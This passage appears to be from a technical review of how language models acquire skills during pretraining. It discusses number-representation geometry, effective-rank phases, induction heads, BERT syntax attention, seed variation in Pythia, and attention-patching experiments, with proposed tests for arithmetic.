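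In fine-tuning, the helix helped while a checkpoint was still learning to add. Once a checkpoint could reach about 80% accuracy without it, the helix lowered accuracy in all four sizes of OLMo-2. Hong and colleagues conclude that the helix speeds up a computation the model is already forming. Their results don't identify a critical period at a fixed number of training steps, because the period when the helix helped shifted with the model's ability and the amount of fine-tuning data.

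Giving early 7-billion-parameter checkpoints the finished model's number geometry made little difference. At the 42-billion-token checkpoint, accuracy after fine-tuning was 18% with or without it, compared with 28% for the helix. So an unusually regular geometry speeds up learning, but these checkpoints weren't held back by the immaturity of their own geometry. In small models trained from scratch, by contrast, using the finished model's geometry helped considerably.

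### How steady growth can lead to a sudden gain

Hong and colleagues found that number geometry in OLMo-2-7B developed well before a related skill, counting a given number of steps on from a number. The geometry reached half its final strength between 4 and 21 billion tokens, while the skill reached half its final level between 84 and 210 billion. For months and hours, the geometry formed equally early, but the skill took between 630 billion and 3.9 trillion tokens. The geometry came first in each case, but the delay varied too much to predict from the geometry when the skill would develop.

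One reason for the delay is that representing two numbers is only part of adding them. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.2-1B on addition. A probe at the position before the answer could read the last digits of the two numbers with 87% and 98% accuracy, but the last digit of their sum with only 13%, barely above guessing. The model still got 94% of sums right at the lengths it had trained on, so the probe evidently missed part of the computation.

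*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) compared right and wrong answers from the same large models, which had to recall two numbers and add them. When a model answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable inside it, but the sum was almost absent. The sum appeared among the leading candidates 10 to 16 times more often when the answer was right.

A good representation can also make the remaining learning quick. Gomezjurado Gonzalez trained a network to halve even numbers, and to triple odd numbers and add 1. With 1,000 training numbers, it generalised near step 44,000. After training, she froze the part that reads the input and trained a new output part on 1,000 numbers. Accuracy on unseen numbers reached 95% within 2,000 steps, compared with 22% when the part that reads the input was untrained.

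However, the reading part didn't clearly improve before the original network generalised. New output parts trained for 1,000 steps reached 30% with the reading part from step 2,000, 33% with the one from step 10,000 and 60% with the one from step 50,000. Most of that improvement came between steps 10,000 and 50,000, the interval in which the original network generalised.

Steady improvement in a model's number representations can produce a steep gain in accuracy without a sudden internal change. Suppose a model stores the last digit of a sum as an angle, with the ten digits 36° apart, and gets the digit wrong if the angle is off by more than 18°. As the standard deviation of the error falls from 36° to 18° and then 9°, the chance of a correct digit rises from 38% to 68% and then 95%. If the model handles three digits this way, with independent errors, the chance that the whole answer is right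 rises from 6% to 32% and then 87%.

Alternatively, the circuit that uses the numbers may form abruptly. Gopalani and Hu's network still went through a plateau when it started with trained embeddings and a trained output layer, because it had yet to learn where to attend. Hong and colleagues found something similar in OLMo-2 checkpoints from partway through training. Replacing a number's helix coordinates with those of another number cut accuracy from 49% to 2% in one checkpoint, so the model was using these coordinates. But making them cleaner, by moving the hidden states of numbers onto an exact helix without further training, raised accuracy by 2 points at most.

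Fu and colleagues' smooth curves cover only the embeddings. An attention head could begin retrieving the right numbers within a few hundred steps without changing those curves.

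## Whole-model geometry during pretraining

Researchers who don't know where in a model a skill will form can measure the whole model's hidden states on ordinary text and look for turning points. Several groups have done this with public checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2. They found that the geometry changes direction more than once while the loss falls steadily, but nobody has yet linked any of these changes to arithmetic.

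### Collapse, expansion and compression

Li and colleagues ran checkpoints of both model families on 15,000 passages of web text, each up to 512 tokens long. From each passage they kept the last layer's hidden state at the last token, which the model uses directly to predict the next token. They then computed the eigenvalues of these vectors' covariance matrix and measured their effective rank and how quickly they shrink from largest to smallest. If the i-th largest eigenvalue is roughly proportional to 1/i^α, a larger α means that fewer directions hold most of the variance. With 1,000 directions, the effective rank is about 180 when α = 1 and about 5 when α = 2.

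Both measures went through the same sequence in models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters:

1. **Collapse.** While the learning rate is still climbing to its peak, the hidden states collapse onto a few directions.
2. **Expansion.** The hidden states spread out again, and effective rank grows two- to threefold.
3. **Compression.** Variance concentrates in the leading directions, and effective rank falls.

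The sequence also appeared in the middle layers and with other text samples. OLMo-2 7B seemed to expand and compress again later in training, so the sequence doesn't always end with the third phase.

To see what the models were learning in each phase, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with simple counts from the training text. For each passage, they found the longest ending that also occurs in the training text and counted what followed it there. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, that ending was four tokens or fewer in 72% of cases. Pythia's agreement with the counts rose during the expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly, so something other than short memorised phrases must explain later improvements.

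Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both expansion and compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly at about the time the agreement with the counts levelled off, and most of the gain came during compression. Li and colleagues suggest that TriviaQA requires a model to combine information from further back in the text, which it learns to do in the third phase.

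The two tests also differ in format. On SciQ a model chooses among four options, so partial knowledge can raise its score, but on TriviaQA it has to produce the answer. If an answer is several tokens long, steady progress on each token can look like a jump, as it can with multi-digit sums. Plotting the probability of the right answers would help separate these explanations.

Li and colleagues also removed directions from the models' hidden states. Pythia-6.9B scored 89.6% on SciQ with all directions intact, 89.3% without the ten highest-variance directions, and 20.2%, no better than guessing, with only those ten. The model's answers therefore depend on many low-variance directions, but effective rank gives most weight to the few with high variance. A skill could form in the low-variance directions and hardly affect effective rank.

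### A small model with the same phases

The three phases also appear in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. It multiplies an input x by a matrix θ to get features, f = θx, then multiplies the features by a second matrix W to get a score for each class. The classes stand in for tokens. Gradient descent trains both matrices on the same loss that language models use. The model has no attention heads, and its task involves nothing like arithmetic.

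1. The model separates the frequent classes first, because they contribute most to the loss. The main directions of the features and of W line up.
2. It grows more confident about the frequent classes. The features spread out, and effective rank rises.
3. It begins to separate the rare classes. There are fewer directions than classes, so it has to reuse the directions it already has. The largest direction grows fastest, and effective rank falls.

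Li and colleagues found two necessary conditions. Some classes must be more frequent than others, and the features must have fewer dimensions than there are classes. When either condition was missing, the features just expanded and levelled off. Language models normally meet both conditions, since some words are far more common than others and a vocabulary has many more tokens than a hidden state has dimensions.

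The proof by Li and colleagues only partly explains the compression. Under simplifying assumptions, it shows that each singular value σ of the features changes at a rate proportional to its own size, dσ/dt = gσ, so for the same g, large singular values gain more than small ones. But if singular values of 3 and 1 both double to 6 and 2, their proportions don't change, and neither does the effective rank. The effective rank falls only if g is greater for the larger direction, and g depends on how closely the model's current errors line up with that direction. The evidence that g is greater for larger directions comes from the simulation.

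If uneven word frequencies and a limited number of dimensions are enough to produce the phases, the phases should appear in nearly any language model, including models that never learn to add.

### Does compression begin near step 65,000?

The change that Biderman and colleagues reported after step 65,000 occurred in Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues followed three models in that range, but they show the phases only on plots and don't state the step at which compression begins, so it is hard to match the timing of the two events. Their published correlations suggest that they used about 20 checkpoints per Pythia model. If these were evenly spaced, they would be roughly 7,000 steps apart.

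Billa's measurements of the 2.8-billion-parameter model are more helpful. Effective rank was already falling at step 50,000, the first step measured, so compression was probably under way at least 15,000 steps before the reported change. Li and colleagues used different text and a different version of effective rank, so compression might not start at exactly the same step in their measurements. No comparable figures exist for the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models. On the evidence so far, the compression overlaps in time with the change reported at step 65,000, but there is no good reason to treat them as one event.

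### The first thousand steps

The clearest geometric changes in Pythia come much earlier, in roughly the first 1% of training. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) measures intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a set of data. A coiled wire has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because distance along the wire locates any point on it. But the coil extends in three directions, so its effective rank can be close to 3.

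They estimated intrinsic dimension from the distances between each hidden state and its two nearest neighbours. For intrinsic dimension d, the second neighbour is at least twice as far away as the first for a fraction 2^(−d) of the points. This is half the points if they lie along a line, and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions.

In Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, intrinsic dimension fell sharply before about step 1,000 and then settled into a new pattern across the layers. Scores on standard language tests began to rise at about the same time. The nearest public checkpoints, at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, are too far apart to show which change came first. The geometric shift also occurred on sentences with shuffled words, so it isn't specific to meaningful text.

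The test sentences came from a template with twelve slots, such as a nationality, a job and an animal, and each slot had fifty possible words. In one version, the researchers filled every slot independently, which gave twelve free choices. In another, the words came in fixed groups of four, which left only three. Untrained networks already had a higher intrinsic dimension on the first version, whether or not the words were in order. Word order began to matter around step 1,000, when this difference largely disappeared for shuffled sentences but settled at about 25 for ordinary ones.

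Comparing two texts at the same checkpoint helps cancel out changes that affect everything the model reads. For arithmetic, one could compare "15 + 23 =" with the same symbols in a random order and check whether a difference appears before the model can add.

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, found an abrupt change slightly earlier. They measured two properties of a document's hidden states at each layer. The first is how far the document's average hidden state lies from those of other documents, relative to the spread of the tokens within the document. The second is the number of directions over which those tokens spread, calculated in the same way as Kazanskii's effective dimensionality. On a graph of these two properties, the later layers of eight finished models from other families all fell in one small region.

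In Pythia-1.4B, almost none of the later-layer states were in that region at step 256, but the great majority were there by step 512. Song and colleagues interpret this as a phase transition. However, no public checkpoint falls between those steps, which span half of the model's training up to step 512. Each state is also classified as either inside or outside the region, so smooth movement across the boundary could look like a jump. Still, a graded measure of how much a state's movement through one layer carries over to the next also dropped sharply in the same interval, to nearly zero.

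The number of directions within documents fell sharply early in training, recovered, and fell again late. Song and colleagues match this pattern to the sequence Li and colleagues describe. The match is useful confirmation because Song and colleagues used different text and a different formula, but it comes from a single training run.

### When the output layer lags behind

Some early gains in performance may come from changes in the output layer alone. In its final step, a model gives each token the score h · w, where h is the hidden state and w is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. The score can therefore change because h changes, because w changes, or both.

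He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, separated these effects. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 gave the wrong verb, "is", a higher probability than "are". Applying the finished model's unembedding matrix to the same hidden state made "are" more probable than "is". Linear probes could also distinguish singular from plural subjects before the model's output used that information. In Pythia models of three sizes, the unembedding matrix reorganised most between about steps 512 and 1,600.

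They then trained models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding matrix. A higher rate closed the gap between the hidden states and the output sooner, with little effect on the final loss. When a skill becomes visible can thus depend on how quickly the output layer learns.

This matters most for gains in the first few thousand steps. Pythia probably learns multi-digit arithmetic too late for the early reorganisation to explain it, but it would be easy to test sums by applying the final unembedding matrix to earlier hidden states.

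### Following individual features

A whole-model measure combines thousands of representations, some of which may change abruptly while others change slowly. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed them separately with a method called a crosscoder. It approximates the hidden state for a token x at checkpoint θ as a sum in which only a few features are active:

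$$a^\theta(x) \approx b^\theta + \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i^\theta$$

The number fᵢ(x) measures how active feature i is on that token, and it is the same for every checkpoint. The vector wᵢ can differ between checkpoints, and its length indicates how strongly the model represents the feature at each one. If the vector for a feature that responds to carries were near zero at step 20,000 and at full length by step 30,000, the feature would have formed between those steps.

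Ge and colleagues applied this to one middle layer of Pythia-160M and one of Pythia-6.9B, at 32 checkpoints. Some features were present in the untrained network. They dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, then faded slowly. Most others began to form around step 1,000. At about the same time, most features turned so sharply that their earlier and later directions were nearly at right angles, and then rotated only gradually.

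Features that respond to the preceding token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features that help continue a repeated pattern arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A language model rated 100 features for complexity. The more complex ones tended to peak later, but the correlation was modest (0.31).

Some features appeared abruptly and others gradually. It is hard to tell how abruptly the later features appeared, because the last eight checkpoints, from step 47,000 to step 143,000, are about 14,000 steps apart.

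*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) also finds that most changes happen early. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, most of what it calls life events fell within the first 10,000 steps. But *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) finds that features kept developing from detectors of particular tokens into more abstract ones even after accuracy had levelled off, so internal changes can happen without a gain in accuracy.

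Ge and colleagues also estimated how much each feature contributes to a task, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. They multiplied the feature's activity by the rate at which the task score changes with that activity. Someone could apply the same calculation to sums, identify the features that matter, and check when they formed. This would be more informative than effective rank, provided the crosscoder's training data contained enough arithmetic for it to learn those features.

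### Effective rank and training settings

The largest challenge to effective rank as a sign of skill comes from Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. They trained 108 OLMo-style models with 4 million to 75 million non-embedding parameters, varying the amount of text, batch size, weight decay and learning rate.

They mostly analyze the effective rank of the unembedding matrix. Larger batches and stronger weight decay both raised it, but neither reliably improved the model. As batch size grew, for example, the loss first fell and then rose, while effective rank kept increasing. Models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss had effective ranks from 40% to 80% of the maximum.

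An appendix also examines the hidden state of the last token, which Li and colleagues measured. The table gives rank correlations between effective rank and the loss on text like the training data. A negative number means models with a higher effective rank tended to have a lower loss.

| Adjustment | Unembedding matrix | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.70 | 0.77 |
| Model size and amount of text, by a scaling-law formula | −0.72 | 0.73 |
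| Model size and amount of text, by linear regression | −0.21 | −0.01 |
| All training settings | −0.13 | −0.12 |

The two ways of adjusting for model size and amount of text give very different results, so the middle rows are largely inconclusive. Once Kulkarni and colleagues controlled for all the training settings, neither correlation was statistically distinguishable from zero. Adding effective rank to model size, computation and amount of text also barely improved predictions of the loss.

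In one result from the appendix, however, models whose hidden states had a higher effective rank did somewhat better after fine-tuning on mathematical web pages, with a correlation of −0.31 after controlling for the training settings. Kulkarni and colleagues found no measure that predicted performance consistently across their tests, and with so many comparisons, some correlations will look strong by chance. The test would still be worth repeating on arithmetic problems.

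These results bear only partly on claims about timing. Kulkarni and colleagues mostly compared finished models with one another, whereas Li and colleagues compared checkpoints of the same model. Effective rank could be useless for ranking finished models and still turn at an informative moment within each run. The unembedding matrix and the hidden states also behave differently. Batch size had a strong effect on the former and hardly any on the latter, although strong weight decay raised the effective rank of both. (Kulkarni and colleagues describe the findings of Li and colleagues the wrong way round, linking low effective rank to memorised phrases and high effective rank to the use of distant context.)

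Kulkarni and colleagues' only comparison over time concerns very small models that get worse late in training. In Pythia-14M, the loss rose near the end as the effective rank of the unembedding matrix dropped sharply. A closely matched OLMo-style model showed neither change. When they trained that model with a smaller batch and less text, its effective rank gradually fell well below the first version's, but its loss didn't rise. From Pythia alone, a researcher might easily have concluded that the falling rank caused the rise in loss.

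### What an average over general text can miss

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 passages stops just before the answer to a sum, and that the model develops a new direction that it uses only there. Suppose that hidden states at those positions vary as much along the new direction as a typical hidden state varies in total. The new direction would account for only 0.1% of the variance in the whole sample. An effective rank of 100 would rise to about 100.3, which is too small a change to notice on a plot.

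On a test set containing only sums, the same direction could account for half of the variance, which would lower an effective rank of 10 to about 6.3. The two measurements would therefore differ greatly in size, and one would rise while the other fell.

A model could also learn to add without visibly changing its behaviour on general text, which depends largely on simple properties of words. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) studied over 1,400 checkpoints from models with several designs, two training datasets and up to 12 billion parameters. All the models went through similar phases. Three properties of a word explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' behaviour: how common it is, how often it follows the preceding words, and how close its meaning is to the context.

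Measuring on arithmetic prompts avoids the problem of dilution, though Billa's small set of such prompts gave no consistent warning in Pythia.

### Curves that bend together

Li and colleagues report correlations of −0.64 to −0.89 between effective rank and SciQ accuracy across the checkpoints of five Pythia models. These are weaker evidence than they look because successive checkpoints of one run are not independent observations. If accuracy only rises and effective rank only falls, their rank correlation is −1 whatever the cause. The number of tokens the model has been trained on would correlate with both just as strongly.

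The relationship also changed sign between phases. SciQ accuracy and effective rank rose together during expansion, but during compression accuracy rose while effective rank fell. The overall correlation therefore depends partly on how many checkpoints come from each phase.

A sudden gain is easier to place in time than a steady one, so the rise in TriviaQA accuracy is better evidence of a link with compression. But compression lasts long enough that the two could overlap by chance. If it takes up the last two thirds of a run, a skill that appears at a random step has a two-in-three chance of appearing during it. The same overlap at several model sizes adds less evidence than it might, because all Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order. Li and colleagues call their findings "primarily correlational".

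Researchers could test the link by copying a run at the end of the expansion and training the copies separately. They could add a penalty that delays compression to some copies, and an equally strong penalty of another kind to the rest. If accuracy on TriviaQA or on sums rose at the same step in every copy, that gain wouldn't depend on compression.

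## Skills other than arithmetic: attention heads and syntax

Researchers can more easily test what causes a sudden gain when they know which part of the model to examine. For a few skills other than arithmetic, they have traced a gain to attention heads whose function is known. In some cases they have also changed when the gain occurred by helping or hindering those heads during training. These cases are a useful standard for judging the evidence on arithmetic.

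### Induction heads

An induction head helps a model continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text. Suppose the text is "Ada Quill met Tom. Ada", and each word is one token. A model with an induction head favours "Quill" as the next word, even if it never saw that name in training. Two heads in different layers produce this result together:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about "Ada" into the hidden state of "Quill". That hidden state now records which token came before it.
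2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Ada" searches for a hidden state that records "Ada" as the preceding token. It finds "Quill" and attends to it.
3. The induction head raises the score of "Quill" as the next token.

Howe's early signal, described above, was the formation of the previous-token head.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers over one training run each. The largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they gave the models a random sequence of tokens twice. During the repeat, they measured how strongly each head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. To measure the heads' benefit, they compared the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. A much lower loss on the 500th token means that the model makes good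 use of the earlier text, which they call in-context learning.

In models with more than one layer, both measures rose abruptly over the same period, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training (1 to 3 billion in the small models). The advantage of the 500th token grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. An advantage of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability.

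The change was large enough to produce a bump in the overall loss curve, the only place where the curve became steeper. Olsson and colleagues say that the emergence of arithmetic would be "microscopic" on such a curve. The window covered 1–2% of training in the large models but a fifth of it in the small models, because those trained on only about 10 billion tokens.

In the large models, the heads and the benefit clearly arrived at around the same time, but the snapshots are too far apart to show which came first. Olsson and colleagues saved the small models every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens, but saved the large ones only each time the step count doubled, so about one snapshot falls inside the window.

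### Moving the gain

A normal one-layer transformer can't form an induction head, because the second head has to read what the first one wrote. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to remove this obstacle. An attention head compares the current token with a vector called a key at each earlier position. They mixed each key with the one before it:

$$k'_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own value of s between 0 and 1. The key at "Quill" can now contain information about "Ada" without needing an earlier layer.

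With this change, one-layer models made the gain that they otherwise never make, and two-layer models made it earlier than unmodified models with the same training. Induction heads and in-context learning changed together. This is much better evidence than the shared window alone, which might have other explanations. In the small models, for instance, the learning rate was still climbing until 1.5 billion tokens, inside the window. The modified and unmodified models had the same learning-rate schedule, so the schedule can't explain the difference between them.

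Removing induction heads from fully trained small models also greatly reduced in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues didn't run this experiment on their large models, where the evidence is mostly correlational. As an alternative explanation, they suggest that a model first learns to combine heads in different layers, and that induction heads are only one of the results. The modified one-layer models are evidence against this as a full explanation, since they have no second layer, but other combinations of heads could still contribute to in-context learning in large models.

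### A forecast from the training settings

The timing of induction heads turns out to be predictable without looking inside the model at all. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the number of passages in each training step, B, and the length of each passage in tokens, C. They dated the heads by the point where their attention score began to rise, and found that the number of steps to that point is roughly

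$$U = \frac{570{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

The heads appear about 23% earlier when the number of passages per step is doubled, and about 35% earlier when the length of the passages is doubled. Model size made no significant difference. For Pythia, which uses 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, the formula gives about step 390. The abrupt geometric change that Song and colleagues reported in Pythia-1.4B also fell between steps 256 and 512, though the overlap may be a coincidence.

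Aoyama and colleagues found that the heads' attention scores jumped shortly before the model became accurate at continuing repeated sequences. But a graded measure, the average rank of the correct token among all 50,257 candidates, improved at the same time as the attention scores.

For the heads to form, copying must also help the model predict the training text. In artificial text, the heads failed to form when token pairs rarely recurred, or when a repeated first token was rarely followed by the same second token as before. In natural text, reducing the share of passages with repeated pairs made the heads develop more gradually but had no significant effect on when they began to form.

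### Complexity in a small language model

Olsson and colleagues knew which heads to look for, but the local learning coefficient, which estimates the complexity of a model's current solution, can be measured without that knowledge. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the coefficient in a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no feed-forward blocks. They divided the training run into stages at the points where the coefficient briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

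| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common phrases and starts to use the positions of tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads start to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Well before the gain, between steps 900 and 6,500, the heads that would later make up the induction circuit began to write to and read from the same directions in the hidden states. Neither the model's outputs nor its attention patterns showed any sign of the circuit yet. However, Hoogland and colleagues knew which heads to examine because they had seen which ones formed the circuit later in training.

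The coefficient is hard to use as a warning. It fell while the previous-token heads were starting to form, although the theory behind the method mainly describes increases. Hoogland and colleagues call the decreases an open problem and leave establishing a causal link to future work. A researcher also needs later checkpoints to see that the curve has levelled off.

A large change in the coefficient doesn't always come with a new skill, either. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a small network to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It had learned to do this by about step 40,000. Over the next 280,000 steps, the coefficient fell sharply while many weights in the final layers shrank to zero. Predictions kept improving for typical inputs but got worse for unusually large ones.

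Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to show up as separate stages. To look for a gain in arithmetic, researchers would probably have to estimate the coefficient from the loss on sums alone.

### Syntax in BERT

The clearest case of an internal change before a gain comes from BERT, a language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT from three random starts and tested whether its attention heads connect words that are grammatically linked. In "The old dog chased two cats", for example, "old" is linked to "dog" and "cats" to "chased". For each type of link, they picked the best head and counted how often its strongest attention fell on the correct word.

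They measured grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a test of 67,000 sentence pairs. One pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence ending in "himself". The model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

BERT's loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. At the start of the drop, the attention score rose abruptly and then levelled off. Grammatical accuracy began to rise steeply shortly afterwards, while the loss was still falling. Chen and colleagues dated each rise by the point where its curve bent upwards most sharply. Both rises were still abrupt when the researchers switched to graded measures (the amount of attention on the right partner and the relative probability of the correct sentence). Learning-rate warm-up had ended at step 10,000, so it can't explain either rise.

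They also measured the intrinsic dimension of BERT's hidden states. It fell for most of training, and steeply just before the attention score rose. It then increased between the rise in attention and the rise in grammatical accuracy, and fell again afterward. This turning point came in the middle of training and close to a particular gain, unlike the early collapse in effective rank. It still may not be specific to grammar, because the model's overall loss was dropping at the time and its fine-tuned scores on most of a set of other language tasks also jumped.

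### Suppressing and promoting the attention pattern

Chen and colleagues then added a loss term that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically linked words. In some runs they applied the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps. Each figure below is an average over three runs.

| Attention between linked words | Loss at step 100,000 | Grammar at step 100,000 | Grammar at step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
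| Unchanged | 1.77 | 74% | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 62% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 77% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 76% |

The damage to grammar wasn't just a result of worse prediction in general. Suppression did raise the loss, but promotion raised it much further and left grammar intact. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attention pattern is necessary for grammatical ability, which is a little too strong, since the suppressed models still scored above chance. The averages at step 300,000 are also imprecise, with standard errors of 5 points for the unchanged and suppressed models. An equally strong penalty on attention between unrelated words would be a useful comparison.

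The timing results are at least as persuasive. Briefly suppressing the pattern made it appear earlier and more strongly once the penalty ended. Longer suppression delayed and weakened it, and long enough suppression prevented the sharp rise. Whenever the rise in attention moved, the rise in grammatical accuracy still came after it. If that order were a coincidence, we would not expect shifting one rise to shift the other.

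When Chen and colleagues used a penalty to suppress the pattern, the loss began to fall early, at about step 6,000. They suggest that the model was learning to use distant words instead of grammatical neighbours. Models did worst when the penalty ended during this change. An intervention can therefore harm a model because of when it ends, which matters for similar experiments on arithmetic.

Across 25 finished BERT models that differed in random seed, the attention score didn't correlate with grammatical accuracy. In the runs where Chen and colleagues promoted the attention pattern, grammar began to improve before the attention score had levelled off. Perhaps the model needs a certain amount of the pattern and gains little from more. If so, comparing finished models would miss a relationship that is clear during training.

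### The same skill at different steps

In BERT, the rises came at about the same point in each run. Other skills depend heavily on the random seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares many models trained on addition with different seeds, and tests them on longer numbers than those in training. At many model sizes, the scores fall into two groups, one high and one low.

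This can create an apparent jump across model sizes. Suppose that successful models score 90% and unsuccessful ones 10%, and that the chance of success is 20% for small models, 50% for medium ones and 80% for large ones. The average score rises steadily from 26% to 50% to 74%. But someone who trains one model of each size could easily see scores of 10%, 10% and 90%.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, examined variation between seeds in general language-model training, using ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes. Average accuracy on standard tests was similar across the runs of each size, apart from two runs of the 410-million-parameter model whose loss spiked during training. Individual answers agreed much less. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, runs with different seeds agreed at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and only about 0.5 from step 10,000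 on. Similar averages can therefore hide differences in what each model has learned.

Baherwani and colleagues used the same 50 runs to look for sudden gains on four tasks:

- **Copying.** The model reads a string of digits, then the same string without its last digit, and has to supply the missing digit.
- **Repeating a word.** The model has seen "attention" earlier in the text and has to complete "atten".
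- **Continuing a numbered list.** The model has to give the next number.
- **Identifying the indirect object.** The text mentions Mary and John and then says that John gave something to someone. The model has to answer "Mary".

A skill counted as acquired at the first checkpoint where the model gave the correct token the highest probability. Larger models acquired the skills earlier on average, but the training step when they did so varied widely between seeds. All ten runs learned to copy at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some smaller models never did.

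This is compatible with Aoyama and colleagues' finding that the timing of induction heads varied little across three seeds, because the heads can begin to form at a predictable step and still take a variable time to outweigh the other influences on a particular answer. The runs differ in both their initial weights and the order of their training text, so we can't tell from them which matters more.

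### Copying attention from a later checkpoint

Within a single run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. Probability is a graded measure, so the jump doesn't come from scoring answers as right or wrong. Several attention heads changed in the same interval. In the copying task, for instance, one head began attending to the preceding token and another to the token the model should copy.

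Baherwani and colleagues tested whether these changes explained the gain by patching between the two checkpoints:

1. They ran the later checkpoint on the prompt and saved every head's attention weights.
2. They ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, replaced one head's attention weights with the saved ones, and recorded the change in the probability of the right token.
3. They repeated this for every head and selected the 16 with the largest effect.
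4. They replaced the attention weights of those 16 heads together.

This recovered most of the gain in the earlier checkpoint. Patching fewer heads recovered less, so no single head accounted for the skill.

The patch changes only which tokens each head draws on. The vectors that the head carries forward, the feed-forward blocks and the output layer all still come from the earlier checkpoint, so that checkpoint could evidently already use the right information once its heads attended to the right tokens. Attention weights are also easier to transfer than hidden states, because a weight of 0.8 on the fifth token means the same thing at both checkpoints, while the format of hidden states drifts during training.

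However, Baherwani and colleagues used one prompt per task for their main results, because different prompts for the same task showed the gain at different steps. They also selected the 16 heads by their effect on that prompt, then measured the recovery on the same prompt. Picking the best heads from a large set will favour any that happen to help with that prompt. A fairer test would select heads on some prompts and measure the recovery on others.

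Selecting 16 heads with each of two different copying prompts, in seven runs of the 410-million-parameter model, gave sets with between 2 and 10 heads in common and an average of 6. Chance would give only one or two. The heads are therefore partly general to copying, but many are specific to the prompt.

Baherwani and colleagues also excluded every head that had increased its attention to the first token from all positions, so that they could focus on patterns they could interpret. Many of the heads with the largest effects were of this type, so the selected heads aren't simply the ones that matter most.

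Because most neighbouring Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, the experiment also can't show whether attention changed before the answers did.

### An equivalent test for arithmetic

None of Baherwani and colleagues' four tasks is arithmetic, and the studies of arithmetic in Pythia described above did not patch attention between checkpoints. Hong and colleagues came closer with OLMo-2, but they transferred number geometry instead of attention, during further training on sums.

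Arithmetic may give a different result, however. In copying, word repetition and indirect object identification, the answer already appears in the prompt, so a model can succeed by attending to the right place. The answer to "226 − 68 =" doesn't appear in the prompt, so the model also needs feed-forward neurons like those that Nikankin and colleagues identified, and better attention won't help until those neurons exist. The numbered list is the closest of the four tasks to arithmetic, but a model may have memorized that 4 follows 3.

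The test would still be worth doing on sums, because either outcome would help locate the change. One could measure the probability of the right answer at every public checkpoint of Pythia-2.8B, find the steepest rise, and patch attention from the checkpoint after the rise into the one before it. Half of the sums would be used to choose the heads, and the other half to test them against an equal number of randomly chosen heads. If patching attention recovered most of the gain, the earlier checkpoint must already have been able to do the calculation. If it recovered little, the next step would be to patch the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, although format drift could make that patch fail.
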